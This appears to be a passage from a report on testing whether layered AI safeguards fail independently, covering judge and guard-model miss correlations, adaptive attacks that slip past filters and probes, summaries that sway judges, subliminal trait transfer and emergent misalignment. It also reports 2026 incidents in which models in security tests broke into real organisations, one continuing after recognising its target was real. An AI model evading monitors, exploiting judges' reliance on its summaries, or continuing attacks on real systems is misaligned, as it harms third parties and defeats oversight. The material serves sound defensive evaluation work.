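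Yang also ran the rule layer and the Claude judges on risky commands that another research team had collected. The rule layer missed 77% of them, and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is independence, pairs that included the rule layer scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main test. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Pairs that included the rule layer were still more independent than pairs of judges, but an operator who relied on the main test would have greatly overestimated the protection.

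### Referrals and changes of model

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human, far more than any other safeguard. If those referrals count as catches, it missed 1.4% of harmful actions and was the best judge. If they count as misses, its miss rate was 9.8%, about the same as Opus's. Counting them as misses also makes it look less independent, because its φ with the other judges rises from between 0.15 and 0.25 to at least 0.33.

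Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether referrals counted as catches, and all five favoured GPT-5.5 when they did. Yang therefore reports every result both ways. An operator with a human reviewer can do better by including that person in the test. For example, if the reviewer wrongly approved a fifth of the 47 referred actions, about nine more would run, and GPT-5.5's effective miss rate would be about 3%.

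A model can also change during a test without the tester noticing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of about ten cases, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the batches. In 36 of these, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each response. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud collection and 32% of those in the tuning collection, so comparing Opus's results on the two collections would partly have meant comparing two models.

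Yang had planned to use only the batches from the version that answered most often. That would have left 279 harmful actions, so Yang kept all the batches and also reported the results for each version separately. The rule layer showed almost no correlation with either version.

Model versions can differ greatly in how many harmful actions they miss. Sonnet 5 missed 95, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. How the cases were presented also mattered, since Opus 4.8 missed 48 in one run and 72 in another. But in all these runs, the judges' misses remained correlated with each other and nearly uncorrelated with the rule layer's.

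That stability may not hold for other stacks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write and check software, recommends measuring the correlation separately for each kind of fault, and again whenever either system changes model, vendor or fine-tuning. A checker may be independent of the system that writes the code on memory errors but share its mistakes about who is allowed to access what.

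### When an attacker adapts to each safeguard

Yang's cases did not change in response to the safeguards, but Alotaibi and Ahmed used automated attackers that searched for prompts to get past the safeguards around a language model. The seven safeguards were the guard model, two filters for unusual text, two probes that read the protected model's internal activity, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that answers several altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. A miss meant the attacker obtained a harmful answer. The attacker could also fail because the protected model refused on its own.

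Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities they distinguish, starting with separate attacks on each safeguard. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, φ was between 0.49 and 0.65, which seems to show that the safeguards share weaknesses.

But Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack three times with no safeguard at all. The correlations between these runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, averaging 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.03 above this average, which is well within the variation between runs. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any pair shares a weakness beyond what the requests, the protected model and the attack produce. It also doesn't show that the safeguards are independent, because a correlation of 0.62 is far from 0.

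To measure how often safeguards miss the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same 800 attack prompts through every safeguard. The guard model blocked 786 of them, but one text filter and one probe blocked none and passed on whatever the model answered. The filter and probe therefore had a φ of 1, which would normally mean that they share every weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed could tell that neither had blocked anything because they had also run the prompts with no safeguard, a simple control that any test of this kind should include.

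Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the safeguards in combination. With the guard model removed, the other six together let through 57% of requests, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Multiplying the six safeguards' separate miss rates gives an estimate of about 14%. Counting the requests that got past all six when each was tested separately gives 47%, which is closer to the measured 57% but still too low.

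Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the safeguards, but chance variation between runs could explain much of it. With no safeguards, a single run of the attack succeeded on 74% of requests. If the outcomes of two runs had a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only about 67% of requests. Counting only requests that succeed in several runs therefore lowers the success rate even without safeguards.

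The evidence for interaction is stronger on harmless requests, where no attacker adds randomness. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused under at least one of them. The combined stack refused 83, including 23 that the model had answered with each safeguard alone. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the instructions instead of just blocking, so together they can cause refusals that none causes alone.

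Alotaibi and Ahmed had another language model judge whether each answer was harmful, and its verdict changed in 4.7% of repeated gradings. It also declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. A second grader judged 167 of these harmful, so counting them all as safe would have made most of the safeguards look better than they were.

The method works poorly when safeguards rarely fail. On a second model with stronger safety training, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests even without safeguards. The three correlations between runs were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, too scattered to serve as a baseline. After two runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed had only the 0.50 figure, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. That result seemed clear, but the third run overturned it. None of 300 attempts got past the full stack. The 3/*n* rule would put the success rate below about 1%, but the attempts used the same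 100 requests three times, so they provide less evidence than 300 separate requests would.

### How much is due to difficulty

Safeguards that share no component can still miss the same hard cases, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out. Before attributing joint misses to a shared model or dataset, an operator should estimate how many would occur because of difficulty alone. One way is to group the cases by difficulty, calculate how many joint misses to expect in each group if the safeguards' misses were independent within it, and add up the results.

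Haiku and Opus had 29 joint misses, compared with 6.2 expected if their misses were independent. If 100 of the 560 harmful actions were hard, and each judge missed 40 of these and 19 of the others, independence within each group would produce 16 joint misses on the hard actions and 0.8 on the rest, or 16.8 in total. Difficulty would then explain 10.6 of the 22.8 excess joint misses, or about 46%.

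That split is invented. The table compares several real estimates, which depend heavily on how researchers measure difficulty. The shares aren't strictly comparable, because Yang explains excess joint misses, Alotaibi and Ahmed explain correlation, and Kohli explains how far a majority vote falls short of what independent judges would achieve.

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
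| Yang | Misses by the other two judges | 54% or 62% |
| Yang | Misses by those judges and the rule layer | 32% or 48% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, first model | Attack's success with no safeguard | 71% |
| Same model, different attack | Same | 48% |
| Second model | Same | 34% |
| Kohli | Disagreement among 100 people | 7% to 14% |

The two figures in each of Yang's rows come from the two ways of scoring referrals. Adding the rule layer to the measure lowers the share because the cases the rule layer misses are a poor guide to which cases are hard for judges. Similarly, the questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adjusting for difficulty as measured by weaker judges left the average correlation between leading judges almost unchanged on one dataset (0.465 before and 0.467 after) and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on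 another.

A measure based on very similar judges has the opposite problem. If all the judges have the same gap in their training, cases in that gap will look difficult, and the adjustment will remove part of the effect the operator wants to find. Any correlation that remains after an adjustment doesn't prove a shared mechanism either, because cases within a group can still differ in difficulty. Yang concludes that the data can't determine the true share.

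Yang also tested whether disguised commands might fool several judges at once. Among cases of similar difficulty, two judges were less likely to miss the same action when it was disguised. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because in the narrower of Yang's two tests, no pair of judges missed more than three of the same disguised actions.

### Results that hold for one attacker

A joint test measures how the stack performs on the cases in the test, and a different attacker may produce very different cases. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's text filters blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. The guard model's misses also depended on the attack. Over three runs, 55 attempts got past the guard model only with the second, smaller attack, and six got past it only with the main attack.

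The results also depend on the protected model. On one set of prompts, the method that answers several altered copies of each prompt cut the attack's success rate from 76% to 54% on the first model. On the second model, the rate was 15% without the method and 17% with it. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend naming the attack and the model when reporting a correlation. They also advise treating the diversity measured with a weak attacker as an upper bound on the stack's diversity.

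Yang's finding that the rule layer and a judge count as about two layers has the same limit, because no attacker adapted to the safeguards during the test. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can write a harmful action that matches none of them, leaving the judge as the only safeguard.

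## Changing one safeguard to see whether another responds

A joint test can show that two safeguards miss the same cases, but not whether one influences the other. φ doesn't show the direction of influence, and cases that are hard for both safeguards raise it just as a misleading summary does. A joint test can also miss influence. If a reviewer relies on an agent's summaries of its own actions, and every summary in the test is accurate, the reviewer's results may look like those of someone who reads the raw log. The difference appears only when a summary is wrong.

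An intervention can reveal the influence because the tester chooses what changes. If the tester changes only the summary, and the verdicts change more often than they do on repeated runs with the original summary, the summary must have affected them.

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Detecting Influence* suggests checking whether one component's response times predict another's verdicts, since timing could carry a hidden signal. In its example, the second component approves 80% of cases after a fast response, 50% after a medium one and 20% after a slow one. This correlation could arise without any influence, because difficult cases may take the first component longer and also deserve rejection more often. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester could delay responses at random and check whether the verdicts change with the delays.

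### Six tests

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the summary | Wording or emphasis | Facts of the case, judge | Changed verdicts, compared with plain reruns |
| Replace the upstream component | The model that writes the summary | Cases, judge | Changed verdicts and misses |
| Withdraw a shared resource | Access to one server, account or log | Cases, all other resources | Which safeguards stop, and whether actions still run |
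| Insert cases known to be bad | A reassuring note, present or absent | The harmful action | Approvals with and without the note |
| Rotate reviewers | Who checks whose work | The mix of cases | Approval and miss rates for each pairing |
| Rerun all tests after an update | One safeguard's version | Cases, other safeguards | Every safeguard's misses, and joint misses |

The first test is more informative if the tester also does the reverse, changing the facts and keeping the text. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports both tests on a single AI agent. The agent read a log and decided whether to move a file, which was locked in one version of the log and unlocked in the other. With its own reasoning, it never moved the locked file. When the researchers gave it reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs, even though the log still showed the file as locked.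 With the reasoning held fixed, changing the log changed the decision in at most two pairs. A judge that receives both an agent's account and the raw log could likewise follow the account when the log contradicts it.

Some newer judges have more channels of this kind. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that exchange critiques with other judges or look up stored evaluations, so an operator may be able to vary several upstream texts.

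Replacing the upstream component is a less precise test. A different model may write summaries that are more accurate as well as differently worded, so a change in the verdicts shows that the judge depends on the summaries but doesn't show which feature of them caused the change.

Withdrawing a resource can test the assumptions in a fault tree. In the invented stack with a rule filter, two judges and a human reviewer, the fault tree was based on the assumption that a safeguard that gives no answer lets the action run. The company could disconnect server 1 in a test copy of the system to see whether actions run or wait, and whether the reviewer really approves them when judge A's summary is missing.

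*Detecting Influence* suggests adding a line to the agent's output that claims the request already has approval. If the action is known to be harmful, the tester should also submit it without the line and count how many more approvals the line produces. One approval with the line isn't evidence of influence, because the reviewer may have missed the harm.

Rotation needs a similar comparison. *Detecting Influence* treats large differences between reviewers' approval rates as a sign that an author may have won some of them over, but some reviewers are stricter than others. Suppose reviewer 1 approves 90% of author A's cases and 70% of author B's, while reviewer 2 approves 75% and 65%. Reviewer 1 is more lenient with both authors, and both reviewers approve more of A's work. The gap between the authors is suspicious because it is 20 percentage points with reviewer 1 and only 10 with reviewer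 2. The tester has to assign cases at random, since otherwise reviewer 1 might get A's easier ones.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an operator wants to know whether an agent's summaries influence a judge that reads both the summary and the action log. The operator collects 400 harmful actions and has the judge review each one three times, in random order and with the same version of the model. Two reviews use the agent's original summary, and the other uses a more reassuring summary that states the same facts.

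The judge's verdict changes in 24 cases (6%) between the two reviews with the original summary, even though the material is the same. Some variation is normal, and the grader in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments also varied. The verdict changes in 60 cases (15%) between the first review and the one with the reassuring summary.

Without the plain rerun, the operator would attribute all 60 flips to the new summary. Judging by the rerun, about 24 would have happened anyway, which leaves an excess of 36, or 9 percentage points. If the rerun had also produced 60 flips, the test would have given no evidence of influence.

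Because the same cases appear in both comparisons, the operator can pair the results.

| | Flips with new summary | Same verdict with new summary |
|---|---|---|
| Flips on plain rerun | 14 | 10 |
| Same verdict on plain rerun | 46 | 330 |

Only the 56 cases that flip in one comparison but not the other help separate the summary's effect from ordinary variation. The 14 that flip both times and the 330 that never flip don't. If the summary had no effect, each of the 56 would be equally likely to flip in either comparison, so they would split about evenly. They split 46 to 10, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 800,000 tries (McNemar's test). The 95% interval for the excess runs from about 5 to 13 percentage points.

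The operator should also check the direction of the flips. Suppose the judge misses 40 of the 400 actions in the first review. In the plain rerun, 12 verdicts change from block to approve and 12 change the other way, so the judge still misses 40. With the reassuring summary, 48 change from block to approve and 12 change the other way, so the judge misses 76 and its miss rate rises from 10% to 19%.

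Counting only flipped verdicts can miss even a strong influence. Suppose a judge approves a certain kind of borderline action half the time, so two runs without a summary disagree on half of these actions. If adding a reassuring summary makes the judge approve all of them, the new verdicts will still disagree with the first run on half. The flip rate stays the same even though the judge now approves twice as many actions.

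### Fingerprint examiners given a misleading story

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports a well-known test of this kind on people. The study used five pairs of fingerprints that five experienced examiners had matched in real cases about five years earlier. Two other examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed all five matches.

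A colleague then showed each examiner their own old pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in its investigation of the Madrid train bombing, which implied that the prints came from different people. The examiners were told to ignore the background story and could take as long as they wanted. They had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year but didn't know that this was the test.

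Only one examiner called the prints a match again. Three now said they didn't match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Charlton, who ran a British police fingerprint laboratory, had been certain that examiners wouldn't change their minds and had urged Dror not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

The study did not measure how often examiners change their decisions without the misleading story. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a later study that provides a rough substitute, in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, the probability that at least four of five examiners would change their decisions is about 1 in 2,000. Even if examiners normally changed a third of their decisions, the probability would be below 5%.

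The story therefore almost certainly had an effect, but a sample of five is too small to show how large the effect is in ordinary work. Dror and colleagues acknowledge using an unusually strong cue, and they expect such problems mainly with smudged or incomplete prints. But the instruction to ignore the background didn't protect four of the five examiners, so an operator shouldn't assume that a similar instruction to a judge or reviewer will work.

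### Judges that favour models trained on their own output

Influence can also pass through training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, so the students differed only in whose answers they had learned from. The three large models then judged the students' answers to new questions against each other.

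Li and colleagues measured how much better a student did with the judge that had produced its training data than with the average of two judges. If each of two judges prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons, the score is 20%. With the two small models they used as students, the average scores were:

| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
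| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The favouritism was strong in both pairs that included Gemini and almost absent in the third. The score compares the judges only with each other, so a score near zero doesn't prove that a judge is fair. If GPT-4o and LLaMA had both favoured the same student equally, the score would still have been zero.

The effect also depended on how closely the judge and the data source were related. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% when the same model was both judge and data source, 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, and 2.8% when the judge came from another series in the same family. The judges from other series were older models, so weaker judging ability may explain part of the drop.

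The judges' bias towards their students didn't seem to come from recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to pick out their students' answers, the judges did about as well as random guessing. But a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer with 82% accuracy, so the training data had left detectable traces. Li and colleagues also had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style while keeping their content. This cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. It made little difference for GPT and LLaMA, whose score was already low.

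Most of these scores don't show which judge was right, since no human had marked the answers. In a separate test on comparisons that people had labelled, GPT-4 wrongly chose answers from models trained on its output more often than it wrongly rejected them, by 17.8 percentage points. If a developer trains an agent on a model's output and then uses that model as a judge, the judge may be too lenient with that agent even if it judges other agents' work accurately.

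### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In Li and colleagues' study, the training data consisted of ordinary answers, whose style could carry the influence. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a trait can pass between models even through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student starts from the same base model but never sees the instruction about cats. When the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

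Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models but less consistently in an open model. Nief and colleagues argued that it is a fragile result of a particular training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights instead of the whole model. The "rank" determines how many weights are added. In their experiments, traits passed best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on context. One student model chose "wolf" 50% of the time when the test included the same standing instruction as its training, and 13% of the time without that instruction. Before training, it chose "wolf" 9% of the time.

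In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute the conclusion about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had compared all ranks at the same learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on traits most strongly. With 25,800 lists of numbers, a student with the lowest rank named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained the whole model. But with 500,000 lists, training the whole model also passed on the trait strongly. The effect is real, but it depends heavily on how developers train the student.

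*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns a similar shift from the numbers. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the trait hardly passed to the student. When they added the shift without giving the instruction, the trait passed. Lineage matters because different base models represent concepts differently, so one model's shift means little in another.

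However, using a different base model doesn't fully prevent transfer. Feng and colleagues found that traits pass weakly between base models through numbers. Traits also pass between base models in a related experiment where the teacher answers ordinary questions. Later researchers traced this to faint hints of the preference left in the text.

A judge trained on output from another judge of the same lineage could therefore pick up some of that judge's traits, even if nobody can see them in the data. Most of these experiments tested simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, so they don't show how readily blind spots would pass from one judge to another.

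### Why updating one component can affect the others

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) summarises a related problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A machine learning model combines its inputs, so changing one can change how it uses the rest. Changing the training settings or the choice of data can have the same effect.

They also warn that improving one model in a group can make the group worse if its remaining errors become more like the others'. The formula for joint misses shows how this could happen in a stack. Suppose judges A and B each miss 10% of harmful cases, with a φ of 0.1, so 1.9% of harmful cases get past both. An update lowers A's miss rate to 8% but raises φ to 0.4, perhaps because A's new training data resembles B's. The share that gets past both judges more than doubles, to 4.1%, even though a test of A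 alone would show an improvement.

An update can also affect components that nobody listed as depending on the one that changed. Sculley and colleagues call these undeclared consumers. For example, a team might save reviewers time by sending them only the actions that judge A gives a risk score above 0.5. If A's developers then correct a tendency to score too high, the scores become more accurate, but fewer harmful actions may reach a reviewer because the 0.5 threshold suited the old scores.

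Narrow training can change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on questions that had nothing to do with programming. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains, they also trained models on the same code presented as material for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

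The 2026 paper traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that exists in the model before the narrow training. Suppressing this pattern during training cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Four unrelated kinds of training data drew on the same pattern, so if this explanation is right, two judges with the same base model could deteriorate in similar ways after quite different updates. But the cause is still in dispute, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

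The side effect isn't inevitable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn the narrow task before the misbehaviour appears. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misbehaviour and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. A developer who tested only the task would see almost no difference between the models trained at the two learning rates.

After any update, an operator therefore needs to rerun the tests for every safeguard, including those that nobody changed, and count the joint misses again. The operator also needs the results from before the update because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out, a safety score for the updated model alone mixes the effect of the update with problems the model already had.

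### Drift over time

Gradual change is harder to detect than change from a single update, for example when an agent and a judge drift towards each other over many rounds of training. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) warns that repeated training of agents could make such changes add up unpredictably.

An operator who compares each version only with the one before can miss a gradual trend. Suppose a judge's miss rate starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point with each update. On a fixed set of 400 harmful cases, the first update adds about four misses, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation. After ten updates, the judge misses about 80 cases instead of 40. The operator should therefore keep the original test cases, their results and, if possible, a frozen copy of the original judge. Running the frozen copy on the agent's latest work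 can also help show whether the agent or the judge has changed. The operator still needs new cases, because developers may have trained later versions on the old ones.

*Detecting Influence* recommends an alarm if the correlation between two components rises by more than 0.1 in four weeks. In a small test, a rise that large can easily happen by chance, so an operator would get frequent false alarms. For example, if two judges each miss 10 of 100 harmful cases in each period, one more case missed by both raises their correlation (φ) by about 0.11.

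### Influence that the tests miss

A test can reveal only influence that passes through the channel the tester changes and affects the behaviour the tester measures. Rewriting summaries, for example, won't reveal an influence that passes through training data. The model that learned to prefer wolves would have seemed almost unaffected to someone who tested it without the standing instruction. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often gain more of a related trait than of the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's trait alone could miss the larger change. Feng and colleagues found students that didn't name the teacher's animal when asked for a favourite but mentioned it when answering everyday questions.

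A component may also behave differently if it recognises a test, which is why Dror and colleagues tested their examiners covertly. An operator can mix altered copies of real cases into ordinary work, as long as a separate control stops any harmful action that the safeguards approve. The operator can also check whether a simple classifier distinguishes the inserted cases from real ones. If it does, an AI agent or judge may be able to as well, and its results may not reflect how it behaves in normal use.

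Finally, an intervention can't detect when two copies of one model independently reach the same harmful decision, because changing one copy's output has no effect on the other. Only testing both on the same cases could show that they fail together.

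## What accidents and operating records show

Accident records can reveal dependencies between safeguards that nobody had listed, because accidents can happen under conditions that no one thought to include in tests or inspections. The nuclear industry has kept such records the longest.

### Nuclear common-cause data

Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures (CCFs) at US nuclear plants for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The lab's *CCF Parameter Estimates* explains that analysts find these failures by searching reports of plant incidents and equipment failures.

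The analysts then code each event by recording how many components the redundant group had, how many failed, what caused the failures and what let the cause reach more than one component, such as an identical design or a common maintenance procedure. Some events require judgement. For example, if a worn part stops one generator and an inspection finds the same wear in an identical generator that still runs, the analysts can count this as a fraction of a joint failure, depending on how close the second generator was to failing.

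The laboratory publishes the results as alpha factors. For a group of *m* components, αₖ is the share of failure events in which exactly *k* components failed:

αₖ = *n*ₖ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₘ),

where *n*ₖ is the number of such events. Suppose plants with two generators each report 100 events. One generator failed in 97 of them and both failed in three, so α₂ is 3%. The beta factor counts failed generators instead of events. Six of the 103 generator failures had a common cause, so β is 5.8%. An analyst who mistook one figure for the other would be wrong by a factor of about two. This conversion assumes that plants test both generators at the same time, and it changes if they test them at different times.

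In larger groups, alpha factors show how often two, three or more components fail together, which β does not. Suppose 200 events in groups of four generators include 190 failures of one generator, six of two, two of three and two of all four. β is then 12%. The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables the whole group, so it would predict more than three times as many failures of all four generators as occurred.

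No plant could estimate these values from its own experience. If a plant tests two generators every month and each fails 1% of its tests, the plant will see a failure about once every four years. If α₂ is 3%, both generators will fail together about once in 140 years. A hundred such plants together would record a joint failure about every 17 months.

Pooling also guards against false reassurance. If α₂ were 10%, a plant would still have about a one in three chance of seeing no joint failures in ten failure events, so such a record doesn't show that α₂ is zero. Analysts therefore start from a prior, an estimate that draws on pooled data, and adjust it as more specific evidence comes in. If the prior carries as much weight as 100 events with three joint failures, the plant's ten events lower the estimate of α₂ only from 3% to 2.7%.

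Alpha factors differ greatly between types of component. *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Zhang, Atwood and Ma, 2023) therefore gives separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and other equipment. *Estimation of the Alpha Factor Parameters for the Emergency Diesel Generators* describes how Korean researchers used an international database of pooled data to estimate alpha factors for one reactor's generators. Most Korean risk assessments had used generic values.

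The NRC also examined why emergency diesel generators failed together between 1980 and 2000 and how plants might prevent such failures, because the parameters don't show an operator what to fix.

Pooled values also describe an average plant and cover only certain groups of components. According to the NRC, its models usually group only redundant components within the same system, because the data come in that form. The models sometimes also group generators at neighbouring reactors that can supply each other. Most of these groups don't account for a cause that disables several kinds of equipment at once, so analysts have to study hazards such as floods separately.

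### Backup power exposed to one flood

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in Japan was a joint failure of this kind. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The emergency diesel generators started as intended and ran until a tsunami reached the plant less than an hour later. The water disabled most of the generators and much of the switchgear that distributes their power. Five of the plant's six reactors lost all alternating current, and three of them melted down.

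Most of the generators needed seawater for cooling, but three used air. Two of those three stood in a separate building and still worked after the flood, but they couldn't supply their reactors because the water had ruined the switchgear they depended on. The third, at the sixth reactor, kept running, and operators used it to cool the fifth and sixth reactors.

To find the connection, an engineer would have had to look beyond the generators themselves, tracing the path from each one to the pumps it powered and checking what else stood in the same basements. Japan's parliamentary investigation commission concluded in 2012 that the disaster could have been foreseen and prevented. A careful zonal analysis could therefore have found the dependency.

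### A backup that ran the same software

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The European Space Agency (ESA, 1996) reported that both of the rocket's inertial reference systems, which measure its motion and orientation, had failed at the same time. Without them, the rocket couldn't steer.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains why the backup didn't help. The two units had identical hardware and software, and both shut down when converting a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format too small to hold it. The backup shut down less than a tenth of a second before the active unit, so the main computer had nothing to switch to.

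The designers intended a unit to shut down when it had an error. They had mainly considered random hardware faults, which a second unit would probably survive. The second unit offered no protection against a software fault because it ran the same calculation on nearly the same measurements. Similarly, running two copies of the same AI judge on different servers helps if a server crashes but not if the judge misunderstands an action.

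The calculation aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. The designers had taken the software from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket with a lower horizontal velocity early in its flight, so years of successful Ariane 4 flights gave no warning of the fault.

### A cloud outage that spread between services

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage affected most services in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region, according to InfoQ (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find the database by looking up its address in the domain name system, the internet's directory.

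Three automated workers keep this directory entry up to date. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that the loss of one does no harm, but they all write to the same entry. One worker fell behind and replaced the current addresses with an old set. Another then deleted that set as out of date, which left the entry empty. The resulting inconsistency stopped all three workers from repairing the entry, so engineers had to do it by hand.

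AWS restored the database in under three hours, but other services had trouble until the following afternoon. The system that launches virtual servers uses DynamoDB to track physical machines. It had lost track of many of them during the outage and fell behind when registering them again. The delays then affected the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. Their automatic health checks failed on new equipment whose network settings had not yet arrived, so the load balancers took working capacity out of service. Engineers had to switch off this safeguard to restore the capacity.

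AWS had planned for its customer support site to survive an outage like this one, and the site did move to another region. Customers still couldn't open support cases, because a system that holds account information returned invalid responses. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if it didn't respond, but not if its responses were invalid. A test that only disconnected the system would not have revealed this problem.

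### Four AI companies and one test environment

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Irregular, a company that builds simulated networks to measure how well AI models can attack them, ran the tests.

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached the internet through Irregular's test environment and broken into a real organisation's systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither company noticed until July, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

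OpenAI (2026) also describes a misconfiguration that left tests connected when they were meant to be isolated. It adds that Irregular had told it about related incidents at other companies from the same test environment. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Hamit (2026) in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Pardesi and Dey (2026) in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

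Google was the last to disclose its incidents, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google did not name its testing partner in its statement, but *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal identified it as Irregular.

| Company | Disclosed | What its models reached | Did the fictional target share a real organisation's name? |
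|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Systems of three organisations | In one of three incidents |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website | Yes |
| Meta | 5 August | One outside service | Not disclosed |
| Google | 18 September | Three websites | In one reported case |

Anthropic's incidents therefore share a cause with the others, an internet connection that should have been closed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to a single test scenario, in which a model attacks a fictional company whose name turned out to belong to a real website. Anthropic describes three scenarios, and the coincidence of names doesn't explain all of the incidents. In one of the other two scenarios, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems then ran. In the other, a model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into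 one.

Irregular also argues that the later disclosures aren't materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed, saying in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a "shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Each organisation that a model broke into counts separately in a measure of harm, but the six runs at Anthropic and the cases at the other three companies may amount to little more than one event in an estimate of how often test environments fail.

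The open connection did so much damage because other protections depended on the isolation. Anthropic had turned off the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard its models, which it says is safe only if the test is properly contained. The models still had their safety training, but the instructions gave them a false reason to think that nothing they attacked was real. People who checked the logs also had difficulty recognizing real attacks because, as Irregular points out, logs of such tests are full of attacks by design.

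Some models stopped when they recognised that their targets were real, but they had already broken in, so their judgement limited the harm without preventing it. Google says that Gemini stopped for this reason in all three of its cases, and one of Anthropic's models eventually did the same. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs but carried on. A third, Claude Mythos 5, suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it wasn't. Anthropic cautions that the incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

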